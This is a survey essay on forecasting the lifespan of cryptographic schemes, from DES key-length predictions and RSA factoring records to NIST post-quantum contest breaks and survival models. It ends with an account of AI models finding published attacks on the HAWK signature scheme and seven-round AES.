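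Hellman's forecast that DES would be insecure by 1989 was eight years too early if the break is dated to 1997, when volunteers on the internet found a DES key in five months, and nine years too early if it is dated to 1998. The forecast may have been about right for secret attacks, since a machine as fast as Wiener's would have cost roughly $6 million in 1989, a small sum for an intelligence agency. Most of the Senate committee's scientists gave DES five to ten years, and that period passed without a public break.

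Both sides assumed that an attacker would have to try the keys one by one. Wiener found that this was still the most practical attack in 1993, even though analytic attacks had improved. The DES forecasts therefore test how well people can predict hardware prices, not advances in algorithms.

### From an attacker's budget to a key length

The 1996 paper by Blaze, Rivest, Schneier and four others recommends keys of at least 90 bits for data that must stay secret for 20 years. The strongest attacker the group considered, an intelligence agency with $300 million to spend on custom chips, could find a 56-bit DES key in 12 seconds. A 75-bit key has 19 more bits, so the same agency would need 12 × 2^19 seconds, or about 70 days, to find it. The group considered this enough for 1995. At Moore's rate, computing power per dollar doubles about 13.3 times in 20 years, so they added 14 bits, for a total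 of 89.

They also predicted that the time needed to find a DES key with $10,000 worth of FPGAs would fall from a year and a half in 1996 to less than a week in ten years. In 2006 researchers built an FPGA machine called COPACOBANA that cost about $10,000 and took 6.4 days to find a key, according to Smart and Thomé (2021), in *History of Cryptographic Key Sizes*.

The group assumed that the best attack is to try every possible key, so its figures are minimums. It warned that cryptographers regard this as "a rash assumption" and that many would recommend keys at least twice as long.

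Forecasts for RSA have to account for better algorithms, which have made factoring much easier. Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T Bell Laboratories included them in his 1995 article for RSA Laboratories' *CryptoBytes*. He observed that earlier predictions about factoring had "uniformly turned out to be too low". For example, two experts wrote in 1967 that trying to factor a number of 25 or more digits would generally only lead to frustration, but by 1970 a new method had factored a 39-digit number.

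Odlyzko first estimated how much computing power would be available. He expected about 2 billion computers in 2004, each running at about 1,000 MIPS. If their owners gave a public project 0.1% of that capacity for a year, the project would have 2 billion MIPS-years. A few people working secretly inside a large organization might have 100 million MIPS-years.

He then estimated the demand. The best factoring method, the number field sieve, collects relations between numbers much as the quadratic sieve does, but it becomes faster for numbers of more than about 110 digits. Its running time for a number n grows roughly as

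exp(1.923 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3))

The formula gives only relative times, so Odlyzko estimated the computing time for a larger number by multiplying the measured time for a smaller one by the ratio of the formula's values for the two. A 119-digit number had taken 250 MIPS-years, from which he estimated 30,000 MIPS-years for a 512-bit number, 200 million for 768 bits and 300 billion for 1,024 bits. A team factored a 512-bit number in 1999 using about 8,000 MIPS-years, so his 512-bit estimate was too high by a factor of almost four, or about two bits.

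Finally, Odlyzko allowed for better algorithms. Between 1974 and 1994 the factoring record rose from 45 digits to 129. This took 5 million times as much computing, whereas the methods of the 1970s would have needed 600 billion times as much. Algorithms had therefore contributed about 17 bits and extra computing about 22. Odlyzko assumed that the two would continue to contribute comparable amounts, so even the secret project could factor a 1,024-bit number in 2004 and one of 1,500 bits or more in 2014.

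Odlyzko called these projections possibilities rather than firm forecasts, and they proved far too pessimistic. Nobody publicly factored a 768-bit number until December 2009, and by early 2025 nobody had published the factors of RSA Laboratories' 1,024-bit number. In *2048-bit RSA keys* (2010), he wrote that algorithms had made practically no progress in the preceding 15 years, and that people had also used less computing power than he had projected.

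Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul's *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (2001) was the first systematic attempt to compare the difficulty of breaking different kinds of cryptography, according to Smart and Thomé. Lenstra and Verheul started from the judgment that DES was good enough for commercial use until 1982. They assumed that power per dollar doubles every 18 months and attackers' budgets every ten years, which for a cipher like DES gives

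key length = 56 + (year − 1982) × (1/1.5 + 1/10)

For RSA, they also assumed that better algorithms would halve the work of breaking a key every 18 months. The formula gives 82 bits for 2016, eight fewer than Blaze and colleagues recommended for about the same date. Both assumed that hardware would improve at the same rate, so most of the gap comes from how strong an attacker each assumed at the start.

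Kleinjung and colleagues wrote in 2012 that key-size estimates such as Lenstra and Verheul's had "proved to be quite resilient" and were still in wide use. That is weak evidence of accuracy, because Lenstra and Verheul recommended sizes that would be as safe as DES was in 1982 and did not predict when anyone would break them. Kleinjung and colleagues proposed measuring the cost of an attack instead of extrapolating it. They ran a tiny part of each attack on computers rented from Amazon and scaled up the bill to estimate the cost of the whole attack. By this method, breaking a DES key would have cost $14,700 in 2012 and $4,500 in 2018, according to Smart and Thomé. The price halved about every three and a half years, less than half as fast as Moore's law would suggest.

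### Brent's line for factoring records

Another way to forecast factoring is to fit a curve to past records. Brent (2000), in *Recent Progress and Prospects for Integer Factorisation Algorithms*, derived the shape of the curve from the running time of the number field sieve. If the available computing power grows by a constant percentage every year, the exponent in the formula above can grow by a constant amount. The factor (ln ln n)^(2/3) hardly changes, so (ln n)^(1/3) should rise in a straight line. Since ln n is proportional to the number of digits, so should the cube root of the number of digits. Brent's fit to the records from 1964 to April 2000 was

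cube root of digits = (year − 1928.6) / 13.24

or year = 13.24 × (cube root of digits) + 1928.6. The cube root of 232, the number of digits in RSA-768, is 6.145, which gives 2009.96, or mid-December 2009. Thorsten Kleinjung and his colleagues factored it on December 12, 2009.

Here are the line's results for six numbers factored since 1999 and for a 1,024-bit number, using the dates that Smart and Thomé list. A negative error means the number lasted longer than predicted.

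| Number | Digits | Predicted | Factored | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-155 (512 bits) | 155 | 1999.7 | August 1999 | Used in the fit |
| RSA-576 | 174 | 2002.5 | December 2003 | −1.4 |
| RSA-200 | 200 | 2006.0 | May 2005 | +0.7 |
| RSA-768 | 232 | 2010.0 | December 2009 | 0 |
| RSA-240 | 240 | 2010.9 | November 2019 | −9.0 |
| RSA-250 | 250 | 2012.0 | February 2020 | −8.2 |
| A 1,024-bit number | 309 | 2018.1 | Not by early 2025 | −7 or lower |

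Brent's line predicted the factoring record very accurately for ten years, although it was luck that its date for RSA-768 was only days off. The record then did not change for almost ten years. It rose by an average of about 7.5 digits a year from 1999 to 2009, but by only 1.8 a year from 2009 to 2020. RSA-250, which has 829 bits, is the largest number on Smart and Thomé's list.

Brent had given a reason to doubt the line, noting that much of the recent acceleration came from algorithmic improvements that seemed unlikely to happen again, though he added that such improvements are very hard to anticipate. One recent improvement was a better way to choose the polynomials used in the number field sieve. With this and other refinements, factoring RSA-155 took only four times as much computing as factoring RSA-140, instead of the expected 6.5 times. Without more such improvements, he expected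 hardware to add three or four digits a year, compared with six or seven on the line.

The record grew more slowly than even that, so the lack of new algorithms can't be the whole explanation. The number field sieve needs about six times as much work for RSA-250 as for RSA-768, according to the formula for its running time. At Moore's rate, hardware would have improved that much in four years, but the new record took ten. If power per dollar doubles only every three and a half years, as the Amazon prices suggest, a sixfold gain takes about nine years. The slower fall in the price of computing may explain most of the delay. AI Impacts estimates in *Progress in general purpose factoring* that the computing hardware behind record factorizations grew ten-thousand-fold between 1988 and 2009, which is close to Moore's rate.

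### What a late record means

A late record is good news for owners of RSA keys, but it doesn't show that a 1,024-bit key was safe in 2018. Academics set these records, mostly with free computing time. Smart and Thomé distinguish these efforts from what governments or criminal organizations could do if they were willing to spend money.

By a rough calculation, factoring a 1,024-bit number would cost about $120 million at 2012 prices. RSA-250 took about 2,700 core-years (years of work by one processor core), according to *RSA-250 Factored* (2020), a post on Schneier's blog. The formula makes a 1,024-bit number about 200 times harder, which comes to 540,000 core-years. In 2012 Kleinjung and colleagues priced a year on the equivalent of a 2007 processor at about $115, for a customer who could wait three years for the result. The $120 million assumes that one of the cores used for RSA-250 does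 the work of two such processors. It leaves out the large, closely connected computer that the matrix step requires, but it is below the $300 million that Blaze and colleagues assumed in 1996 an intelligence agency could spend.

Brent also wrote that 1,024-bit keys "should remain secure for at least fifteen years" unless someone discovered a completely new algorithm or built a practical quantum computer. As far as the public record shows, that claim held, since nobody had published a factorization of a 1,024-bit key by 2015. It is also better than most such claims because Brent gave a date and named the events that would invalidate it.

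### MD5 and SHA-1

Rivest designed the hash function MD5 in 1991. Its digest has 128 bits, so a generic search for a collision takes about 2^64 tries, and Rivest conjectured that no attack would be faster. In 1996 Hans Dobbertin found a collision in the compression function, which MD5 applies to each block of a message. Although this was not a collision in the full function, cryptographers began to advise against using MD5. In 2004 a team led by Xiaoyun Wang produced a collision in the full function. Soon afterwards Lenstra and others made two different certificates, the documents used to verify a website's identity, with the same MD5 hash.

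Smart and Thomé write that ordinary computers can now find MD5 collisions in specific situations within hours. If a computer calculates 10 million MD5 digests a second, it calculates about 2^37 in three hours. The original claim of 2^64 was therefore about 27 bits too high, equivalent to 40 years of hardware progress at the rate of Moore's law.

Users of both hash functions had plenty of warning. Eight years passed between Dobbertin's result and the first MD5 collision, and 12 between the theoretical attack on SHA-1 in 2005 and the first SHA-1 collision in 2017. Many did not use that time to switch, and attackers later exploited MD5 in real systems. (Smart and Thomé date the first SHA-1 collision to 2015 and its cost to $2,000, but that result was a freestart collision, in which the attacker also chooses the value the function starts from.)

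Once a theoretical attack exists, it's possible to forecast when it will become affordable. In October 2012 Schneier published such a forecast for SHA-1 by Jesse Walker, a cryptographer at Intel. Walker started from an attack by Marc Stevens, which he took to need 2^60 SHA-1 computations. He estimated what it would cost on Amazon's servers, and halved the price every 18 months:

| Year | Forecast cost of a SHA-1 collision |
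|---|---|
| 2012 | $2.77 million |
| 2015 | $700,000 |
| 2018 | $173,000 |
| 2021 | $43,000 |

He concluded that organized criminals would be able to afford a collision by 2018 and a university research project by 2021.

Walker's schedule implied that a collision would cost about $275,000 in 2017. Stevens and his colleagues at CWI and Google produced the first one that February. They estimated that renting the hardware for its most expensive phase would cost between $110,000 and $560,000, depending on how long the attacker could wait for low prices. Walker's figure falls inside that range partly because two errors offset each other. The attack took 2^63.1 computations, almost nine times as many as he assumed, but each one cost much less than he assumed because the team used graphics cards.

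By 2020, Walker's schedule was too high. It gives about $69,000 for an ordinary collision that year, but Leurent and Peyrin put the cost at about $11,000, which is 2.6 bits lower. Most of the difference comes from their improvement to the attack. They also carried out the more dangerous chosen-prefix attack for less than $100,000.

### Do forecasts that assume progress do better?

The record suggests that forecasters who assume steady progress are right within a few years or too pessimistic, while claims that assume no better algorithm can fail badly. These are the dated forecasts above, with each error in years measured to the first public break:

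| Forecast | Expected | Happened | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman (1979): DES insecure | By 1989 | 1998 | −9 |
| Odlyzko (1995): 768-bit number factored | About 2004 | 2009 | −5 |
| Odlyzko (1995): 1,024-bit number within reach | 2004 | Not by early 2025 | −21 or lower |
| Blaze and colleagues (1996): DES key in a week for $10,000 | 2006 | 2006 | 0 |
| Brent (2000): 250-digit number factored | 2012 | 2020 | −8 |
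| Walker (2012): SHA-1 collision affordable for criminals | 2018 | 2017 | +1 |

Only Walker's forecast overestimated how long the scheme would last, and it was off by one year. The largest error is in Odlyzko's forecast for 1,024-bit keys, which is hard to score because it described a secret attack. However, he expected a public project to have 20 times as much computing power as that attack, and no public project has broken a key of that size.

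The claims that made no allowance for a better algorithm have much larger errors. They were wrong by about 19 bits for SHA-1, about 27 for MD5, 64 for RSA-129 (in Rivest's letter), at least 65 for SIKE and 82 for Rainbow. A forecast that is eight years too early is wrong by only about five bits at the rate of Moore's law.

But the contrast is less clear than these figures suggest. Everyone who forecast the life of DES assumed that trying keys would remain the best practical attack, and it did. Brent's 15-year claim for 1,024-bit keys also assumed no new algorithm, and it held. Forecasts that rely on this assumption become enormously wrong when someone finds a much better attack. As with the prize challenges, the famous failures can't show how often that happens.

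Odlyzko's forecasts allowed for algorithmic progress, but this did not make them accurate. Even without the allowance, his figures would have put a 768-bit factorization within reach of a public project by 2004 and a 1,024-bit one by about 2014. The allowance made the 1,024-bit date ten years earlier, and so further from the truth. It was meant to cover algorithmic advances of a kind that had happened repeatedly before 1995 but did not happen in the next 15 years.

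The extra computing needed for a safety margin in key length depends on the scheme. Blaze and colleagues point out that encrypting with a 128-bit key typically takes little more computing than with a 40-bit key, so being too pessimistic about how long a cipher like DES will last does almost no harm. With RSA, the computing needed rises steeply with key length. Odlyzko warned that safe keys might have to be "unpleasantly large", and suggested that 10,000 bits might sometimes be prudent for extremely sensitive information.

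## How many competing designs survived

To estimate what share of schemes fail, researchers have to choose a group before anyone knows the results and follow every scheme in it, rather than rely on famous breaks. Cryptographic contests supply such groups because the entries arrive at about the same time and the organizers publish them. In the best-documented contest, cryptanalysts broke almost half of the entries within six years.

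### The 69 post-quantum entries of 2017

Bernstein's 2023 study follows all 69 submissions that NIST posted in 2017 for the contest that included Rainbow and SIKE. He included them all because choosing among them could have biased the result, even unintentionally. For each scheme, he scored the smallest version meant for real use as it stood in 2017, ignoring later repairs.

By the rule described earlier, a scheme counts as broken only if published attacks clearly put it below the level of AES-128. If an attack works only occasionally, Bernstein divides the computation it needs by its chance of success. An attack on the LEDAcrypt schemes, for example, takes about as much computation as 2^49 AES operations but recovers only one key in 2^48, so he rates it at 2^97. An attack on the signature scheme HiMQ-3 reportedly needs about 2^110 arithmetic operations, but he lists the scheme as unbroken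 because it isn't clear that this is less work than breaking AES-128.

These are the results as of November 2023. The last row follows from the two above it:

| Group | Schemes | Broken | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken at the end of round 1 (January 2019) | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Unbroken, and selected by NIST for round 2 | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Unbroken, but passed over by NIST | 20 | 2 | 10% |

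(NIST actually announced 26 candidates for round 2. Some were mergers of several entries, and Bernstein left out two that he considered new designs.)

He compared these figures with the hypothesis that at least 90% of each group would be secure. If each scheme independently had a 10% chance of failing, ten or more of the 28 selected schemes would fail about once in 4,000 tries.

The total of 33 depends very little on how researchers estimate the effort an attack requires. For 20 of the schemes, researchers demonstrated the attack or showed that it is almost instantaneous. They could forge WalnutDSA signatures in under a second, and could read messages encrypted with SRTPI faster than the intended recipient could. Of the other 13, only EMBLEM is near the threshold, at 7 bits below it. The next closest, the two LEDAcrypt schemes, are 31 bits below it. None of the 33 breaks used a quantum algorithm,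 though the contest was meant to find schemes that resist quantum computers.

Bernstein had a stake in the competition he scored. In *ROUND 2 OFFICIAL COMMENT* (2020), he writes on behalf of the team behind NTRU Prime, one of the 69 entries. According to Slashdot's *Mathematician Warns US Spies May Be Weakening Next-Gen Encryption*, he has also accused NIST of errors in its security calculations for Kyber-512, a rival scheme, which NIST denies. But he names the attack behind each verdict, so readers can check it. NIST's list of entries broken in round 1 includes 18 of the 21 on his list.

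### A third of new designs fail in about a year

Most of the breaks came early. *Crypto horror stories* (Bernstein and Lange, 2020) counts eight of the 69 schemes as attacked by the end of 2017, within weeks of publication. By January 2019, after about 13 months, cryptanalysts had broken 21 schemes, leaving 70% unbroken. By November 2023, after six years, they had broken 33, leaving 52%. After round 1, an average of about 6% of the remaining schemes broke each year, about a fifth of the rate in the first year.

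*Cryptographic competitions* (Bernstein, 2024) gives a similar figure for the contest that produced AES. Cryptanalysts broke five of the 15 entries within 12 months, so Bernstein estimates a one-year failure rate of about a third. He adds that this sample is small and should be replaced with much more data.

Some of that data has come from a second NIST contest, for additional signature schemes. *Status Report on the First Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2024) reports that NIST accepted 40 of the 50 entries it received in June 2023. In its overview *NIST's Post-Quantum Signature On-Ramp Process*, ISARA, a company that sells quantum-safe cryptography, counted 13 total breaks by early 2024.

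| Contest | Entries | Broken early | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES (1998) | 15 | 5 (33%) | 12 months |
| Post-quantum (2017) | 69 | 21 (30%) | About 13 months |
| Additional signatures (2023) | 40 | 13 (33%) | Less than a year |

The counts agree so closely partly by luck, since they follow different rules. NIST also checked the 40 signature schemes only for completeness, and it acknowledged when it announced them that it already knew of attacks on the security claims of some. Still, about a third is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that a new public design will fail in its first year, if nothing else is known about it.

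A scheme can still be broken after NIST selects it for a further round. NIST chose 14 of the 40 signature schemes in October 2024, and nine went on to a third round in May 2026, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026). In 2026 Thom Wiggers of the company PQShield, who maintains a public comparison of the schemes, marked six versions of SNOVA, one of the nine, as broken. Another of the nine, HAWK, left the contest that July after a new attack, according to Encryption Consulting.

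Older contests had mixed results after selection. The organizers of eSTREAM, a European contest for stream ciphers, chose eight winners from 34 entries in 2008. Five months later they removed one, F-FCSR, because an attack could break it very efficiently from 13 megabytes of its output. CAESAR, a contest for ciphers that both hide and authenticate a message, ended in 2019 with six winners from 56 entries. Bernstein, who was its secretary, wrote in January 2024 that no problems with any of them had become public in 59 months. He also reports that NIST's SHA-3 contest for a new hash function went from 51 entries to one, but he doesn't report how many were broken. That number can't be inferred from the eliminations, because organizers also drop schemes for other reasons, such as slowness.

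### Why NIST's choices did worse than its rejects

Of the schemes NIST selected, 36% failed, compared with 10% of those it passed over that were unbroken at the time. Bernstein calculates that a random choice of 28 of the 48 schemes would have had less than a 1% chance of doing so badly.

That calculation probably overstates the evidence. It gives the probability that at least ten of the chosen schemes fail and that no more than 12 of the 48 fail in all, so the low total also reduces the probability. Fisher's exact test, which is more common, takes the 12 failures as given and calculates how often a random choice of 28 schemes would include at least ten of the failures. That probability is about 4%.

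As Bernstein points out, the failures were also not independent. One paper broke four of the selected schemes, which all used the same kind of error-correcting code. Another broke both LEDAcrypt schemes, and a third broke both of the rejected schemes that failed. If schemes broken by the same paper count as one, 6 of 24 selected schemes failed, compared with 1 of 19 rejected schemes. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 9% of the time, so the difference may be partly or wholly luck.

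If it is real, one explanation is that NIST favored speed and that fast schemes are less secure. The fastest version of almost any design is the one with the smallest keys or the fewest rounds of scrambling, so choosing for speed can favor designs with the thinnest security margins. The rejects included some very slow designs. NIST called three of them too inefficient, including two versions of RSA adapted to resist quantum computers. But NIST published little about how it weighed speed against security, so this explanation is hard to check.

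Another explanation is that selection attracts attackers. Cryptanalysts have limited time and prefer targets that might become standards, so the rejects may have had less scrutiny. One attack applied to three related signature schemes, but its inventors worked out numerical examples only for GeMSS, the one NIST had selected, which is a small sign of this preference. But several rejects closely resemble selected schemes, and an attack on one would often apply to the other. For example, the rejected Gravity-SPHINCS is very similar to SPHINCS+.

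More time could help separate the two explanations. If the rejected schemes are as weak as the selected ones, cryptanalysts should eventually find more attacks on them, although they may also continue to neglect them. Six more breaks among the rejected schemes, with none among the selected ones, would raise the rejected schemes' failure rate to 40%, above that of the selected schemes. For now, the record gives no reason to treat selection by NIST as evidence of more security than surviving round 1 already suggests.

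Even contest finalists may get less scrutiny than their status suggests. The AES organizers allowed nine months for final comments on five finalists. A group of European experts judged the effort spent on them "very limited" compared with the 17 person-years IBM had put into DES.

### Predicting how long a scheme will last

Bernstein models a new scheme as having a probability p(M) of being publicly broken within M months, and a probability p(∞) of ever being broken. If a contest picks a random winner from the entries still unbroken after 36 months, the chance that the winner is breakable is

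(p(∞) − p(36)) / (1 − p(36))

Suppose that out of 1,000 schemes, 100 break within 36 months and ten more by month 180. A scheme that survives the first 36 months then has at least a 0.01/0.9 chance, or about 1.1%, of breaking by month 180. He finds it odd that cryptographers worry about a 2^-64 chance of choosing a weak key but not about a 1% chance of choosing a weak scheme.

The 2017 entries suggest a much larger risk. With p(13) = 21/69 and p(71) = 33/69, a random scheme that was unbroken after 13 months had at least a 25% chance of being breakable. If a contest picks the fastest unbroken entry instead of a random one, the formula must use the probabilities for fast schemes only. If fast schemes are more likely to fail late, this contest would do worse than one that picks at random.

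All 69 entries have the same age, so the percentage still unbroken at each age gives their survival curve. For schemes of different ages, statisticians use the Kaplan-Meier estimator. At each age when a break occurs, it multiplies the survival estimate by the fraction of schemes under observation that survived that age. In a hypothetical group of five schemes, two broke at ages 2 and 6, and the others remain unbroken at ages 4, 10 and 25. At age 2, four of the five survive, so the estimate is 80%. At age 6, only three schemes are still under observation, because one has already broken and another is only 4 years old. Two of the three survive, so the estimate falls to 80% × 2/3, or 53%.

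No scheme was broken after age 6, so the curve stays at 53%. Taken literally, this means the 25-year-old scheme will never be broken. The estimator has this flaw whenever the oldest scheme is unbroken, and the oldest schemes are often the ones people most want to know about.

Brown (2021), in *Layering diverse cryptography to lower future secret attack risks*, assumes that every scheme is breakable in principle and that its chance of surviving an amount t of further analysis is e^(−At), where A is a constant that differs from scheme to scheme. Here t measures how much thought people put into attacking the scheme, not calendar time.

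Nobody knows A for a particular scheme, but its record so far gives some information. Suppose that all values of A are equally likely at the outset. If the scheme then survives an amount T of analysis, each value of A has to be weighted by e^(−AT), the chance that it would have allowed the scheme to survive. Averaging the chance of surviving a further t over all values of A gives

∫e^(−A(T+t)) dA ÷ ∫e^(−AT) dA = (1/(T+t)) ÷ (1/T) = T/(T+t)

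A scheme therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. If analysis proceeds at a steady pace, T and t can be in years:

| Further years | Chance for a 2-year-old scheme | Chance for a 25-year-old scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 96% |
| 5 | 29% | 83% |
| 10 | 17% | 71% |
| 25 | 7% | 50% |

The results depend heavily on the assumption of a steady pace. If attackers work twice as hard in future, ten years count as twenty, and the older scheme's chance of lasting ten years drops from 71% to 56%. The assumption about A matters even more for young schemes, because it makes very high hazard rates as likely as low ones.

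The 2017 entries survived far more often than the rule predicts. At the end of round 1, the 48 unbroken schemes were about 13 months old. The rule gives each of them an 18% chance of lasting another 58 months, until November 2023, but 75% did. The rule predicts that survival rate for schemes about 14 years old. This may be because many of the designs were based on problems that cryptographers had studied for years before the contest. The six CAESAR winners also did better than predicted. They were about five years old when selected, so the rule gives each an even chance of lasting another 59 months, but all six did. Time since publication is thus a poor measure of T for a new version of an old idea.

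### Bernstein's objection and Brown's reply

Bernstein objects that Brown's model can't be tested. Each scheme has its own value of A, so a break confirms that the scheme was breakable, and if nobody finds a break, that only means nobody has thought about the scheme for long enough.

Brown replied that both models can be written as survival curves, and that the disagreement is about what "breakable" means. In Bernstein's model, a scheme is breakable if the public would find an attack given unlimited time. Brown calls an attacker who already has every such attack "prescient", like a time traveler who brings the attack back from the future. Real attackers have limited time and skill, so Brown thinks cryptographers should claim only that nobody on earth will find a practical attack, not that none exists. Years of failed attempts are reasonable evidence for the weaker claim but little evidence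 for the stronger one.

This defends the assumption that every scheme is breakable, but it doesn't answer the objection about testing. The T/(T+t) rule at least partly answers that objection, because it sets the odds in advance and anyone can compare them with what happens to a whole group of schemes. The comparison with the 2017 entries shows that the rule can fail, at least when T is the time since publication.

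Bernstein (2026) prefers to predict failures from measured rates. In a mailing-list message, he cites a study of cryptographic software that found roughly one published vulnerability per 1,000 lines of new code. About one in eight of these vulnerabilities was severe. A new algorithm that needs 8,000 lines of code should therefore introduce about eight vulnerabilities, one of them severe. These are flaws in the software rather than in the scheme itself, but the method gives a number that anyone can check later.

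Brown developed the model to estimate how much safer it is to encrypt data with two different schemes, so that an attacker has to break both. According to the table above, a 25-year-old scheme has a 29% chance of breaking within ten years, and a 2-year-old one has an 83% chance. If the breaks are independent, the chance that both happen is 24%, only slightly lower than for the older scheme alone. If the younger scheme instead had the 75% survival rate of the 2017 entries, which covers about five years rather than ten, the risk would be roughly 7%. Brown concludes that using two schemes is worth the extra overhead for highly sensitive data.

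### How sure Kyber's designers were

Security estimates can be very uncertain even for a scheme that nobody has clearly broken, such as Kyber, which NIST selected for standardization in 2022. Kyber's designers estimated that the smallest version, Kyber-512, exceeds NIST's minimum by 8 bits, but they allowed for an error of 16 bits in either direction. Their more detailed analysis found that breaking it would take between 2^135 and 2^165 gates.

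Bernstein cites a later improvement that removes almost 10 bits from the designers' estimate, which would bring it to about 2^141, just below the minimum. In late 2022 NIST began to account for the work of fetching data from a large memory, which it thought might add 20 to 40 bits. Bernstein disputes this calculation but still counts Kyber-512 as unbroken, since the published estimates don't settle the question. Bernstein and Chou (2023) warn in *CryptAttackTester* that such estimates often turn out to be wrong and that the errors sometimes go unnoticed for years.

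The uncertainty extends well beyond Kyber, which belongs to a family of schemes based on lattices. Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and an attacker must find unusually short distances between the points. Twelve of the 28 schemes that NIST selected for round 2 are lattice-based, and none of them is among the ten that broke. A large improvement in lattice attacks could therefore change many of Bernstein's verdicts at once.

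### What the long survivors have in common

AES, RSA and McEliece have all lasted more than 25 years. McEliece is an encryption method from 1978. It turns a message into a codeword of an error-correcting code and adds deliberate errors that only the holder of the private key can efficiently remove. One version, Classic McEliece, was among the 28 selected schemes and remained unbroken in Bernstein's study.

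In each case, attackers have mostly made gradual progress. The leading attack on McEliece guesses which parts of the codeword are free of errors and then solves for the message. Researchers have refined this approach for decades without replacing it. Factoring methods also improved in several steps, and RSA's users responded with longer keys. RSA has survived as a design, but only against ordinary computers, and some key sizes once in use are no longer secure.

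AES uses ten rounds for a 128-bit key. Bernstein estimates that eight would give 128-bit security against the attacks known today. *Too Much Crypto* argues that decades of analysis with diminishing returns justify using fewer rounds in AES and several similar schemes. It also quotes Schneier, who gave the opposite advice in 2009, recommending two or three times as many rounds as anyone can break. By Bernstein's figures, AES has fewer rounds than Schneier recommended but has still survived. Serpent, a finalist that lost to AES partly because it was slower, has 32 rounds and by the same figures needs only about 12.

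Picking out survivors after the fact is as misleading as picking out failures. Before 2022, a list of schemes that had stood up well could have included SIKE, which was advertised as "a decade unscathed". MD5 went 12 years without a public collision. A long history is some evidence of strength, but the three survivors received far more analysis during theirs than SIKE did.

Warnings from experts may be a better guide than age alone. Cryptanalysts had raised concerns about both MD5 and SIKE years before anyone broke them. Bernstein explains that attacks usually begin when an expert notices a dangerous structure like one in an already broken scheme. He tried to use such judgments in CAESAR by filling the selection committee with leading cryptographers, though he says he doesn't know how to prove that this works better than picking the fastest unbroken entry. But anyone can, with enough effort,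 find a chain of resemblances from any scheme to a broken one, and rival teams have a reason to do so.

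## What happened when AI joined the search for attacks

Until 2026 the supply of skilled attackers grew slowly, so nobody could observe how a sudden increase in effort would affect schemes that had survived for years. AI models brought that increase in 2026. In July and November, the AI company Anthropic published three main results by its models: an attack that eliminated a candidate from a NIST contest, a faster attack on a weakened form of AES, and a proof that a quantum algorithm can exploit the structure behind two of NIST's new standards. This natural experiment is flawed because Anthropic chose the targets and has mostly described the searches that succeeded, and both it and its rival OpenAI are keeping some findings secret.

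### HAWK

HAWK is a signature scheme valued mainly for its efficiency. It was one of the nine candidates left in NIST's second contest and had come through two years of expert review. In June 2026, Anthropic told HAWK's designers about an attack found by Claude Mythos Preview, a model then not released to the public. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave the model organizational advice, such as how to keep track of ideas.

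For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers provided as a challenge, the attack cut the expected work from 2^64 to 2^38 operations, so the original estimate was 26 bits too high. The attack program runs in a few hours. The versions meant for real use still take too much computation to attack, so the break is only theoretical for them. But they probably lost more than 26 bits, since the attack roughly halves the bits of security and they had more to begin with. Doubling the key size could have made up the loss, but it would have removed much of the reason to choose HAWK. The designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after Anthropic published the attack on July 28, according to the newsletter qtonicquantum, though they had already known about the attack for weeks.

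HAWK's public key describes a simple lattice in coordinates that hide its simplicity, and the private key is in effect the rotation that lines the lattice up again. Many lattices have symmetries, called automorphisms. A sheet of squared paper, for example, looks the same after a quarter turn. Some symmetries of HAWK's lattice are obvious from its construction and don't help an attacker. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find another could mount an attack, but they had not settled whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found efficiently. Claude found one, which lets an attacker who has worked out one part of the lattice infer another part, so the attack can work on blocks about half as large as before.

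Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, wrote on his blog Cryptography Engineering that the attack involved no fundamentally new mathematics, only a much more thorough use of well-known tools. The attack that broke SIKE had similarly relied on a theorem that was then 25 years old. Persistence may have been what was missing before. Several copies of the model worked on HAWK together. The first to examine the key idea rejected it as infeasible, but a second kept going, found a way to exploit it, and exchanged messages with the first until both agreed that the attack worked.

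HAWK's failure was not unusual in itself. In the 2017 contest, about 6% of the schemes still unbroken after the first round were broken in each later year. At that rate, nine candidates would produce about one break every two years, even without AI. This break was new because it cost only twice the larger SIKE prize and the buyer needed no expertise in the subject.

### Seven rounds of AES

Cryptanalysts measure progress against AES by attacking versions with fewer than the full ten rounds. By 2013, they had attacks on seven rounds that were, in theory, faster than trying every key. Mythos Preview made the best attack of one type 200 to 800 times faster, a gain of 8 to 10 bits.

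It was a meet-in-the-middle attack. The attacker computes a huge table of what can happen in the middle rounds, then works inward from the message and its encrypted form and looks for a match in the table. One stage of the earlier attack required trying 256 values and looking up each one. Claude devised a fingerprint, which it named the Möbius Bridge, that is the same for all 256 values, so the attacker no longer has to try each one. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but Claude found other savings that made up for much of the extra time.

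The new attack still takes 2^89 operations. It also requires someone who holds the key to first encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice, which would take about 1.3 million years at a billion billion encryptions a second. Claude's improvement doesn't reduce the number of messages, so it speeds up what was already the smaller part of the job. The attack still covers only seven of full AES's ten rounds, and the result doesn't change Bernstein's estimate that eight rounds would give 128-bit security against known attacks. Green adds that the size of the speedup is somewhat uncertain, since nobody can run the attack to measure it.

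Claude had the central idea within days and refined the attack within about a week. Two people at Anthropic then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct, and researchers there spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to check the result and write it up. The HAWK attack was much easier to verify, because anyone can run the program on a fresh key and see whether it works. Green regards this kind of checking as the new bottleneck, since models are better at producing results that look real than at producing real ones.

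Anthropic went on to try other ciphers. It describes these results as preliminary, though it has run the attack on LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, from start to finish:

| Cipher | Rounds attacked | Best earlier attack | Claude's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 | 2^97 to 2^99 operations, 2^105 chosen messages | 2^89 operations, 2^105 chosen messages |
| LEA | 13 of 24 | 2^86 operations, 2^98 pairs of messages | Under an hour on a desktop, fewer than 2^30 messages |
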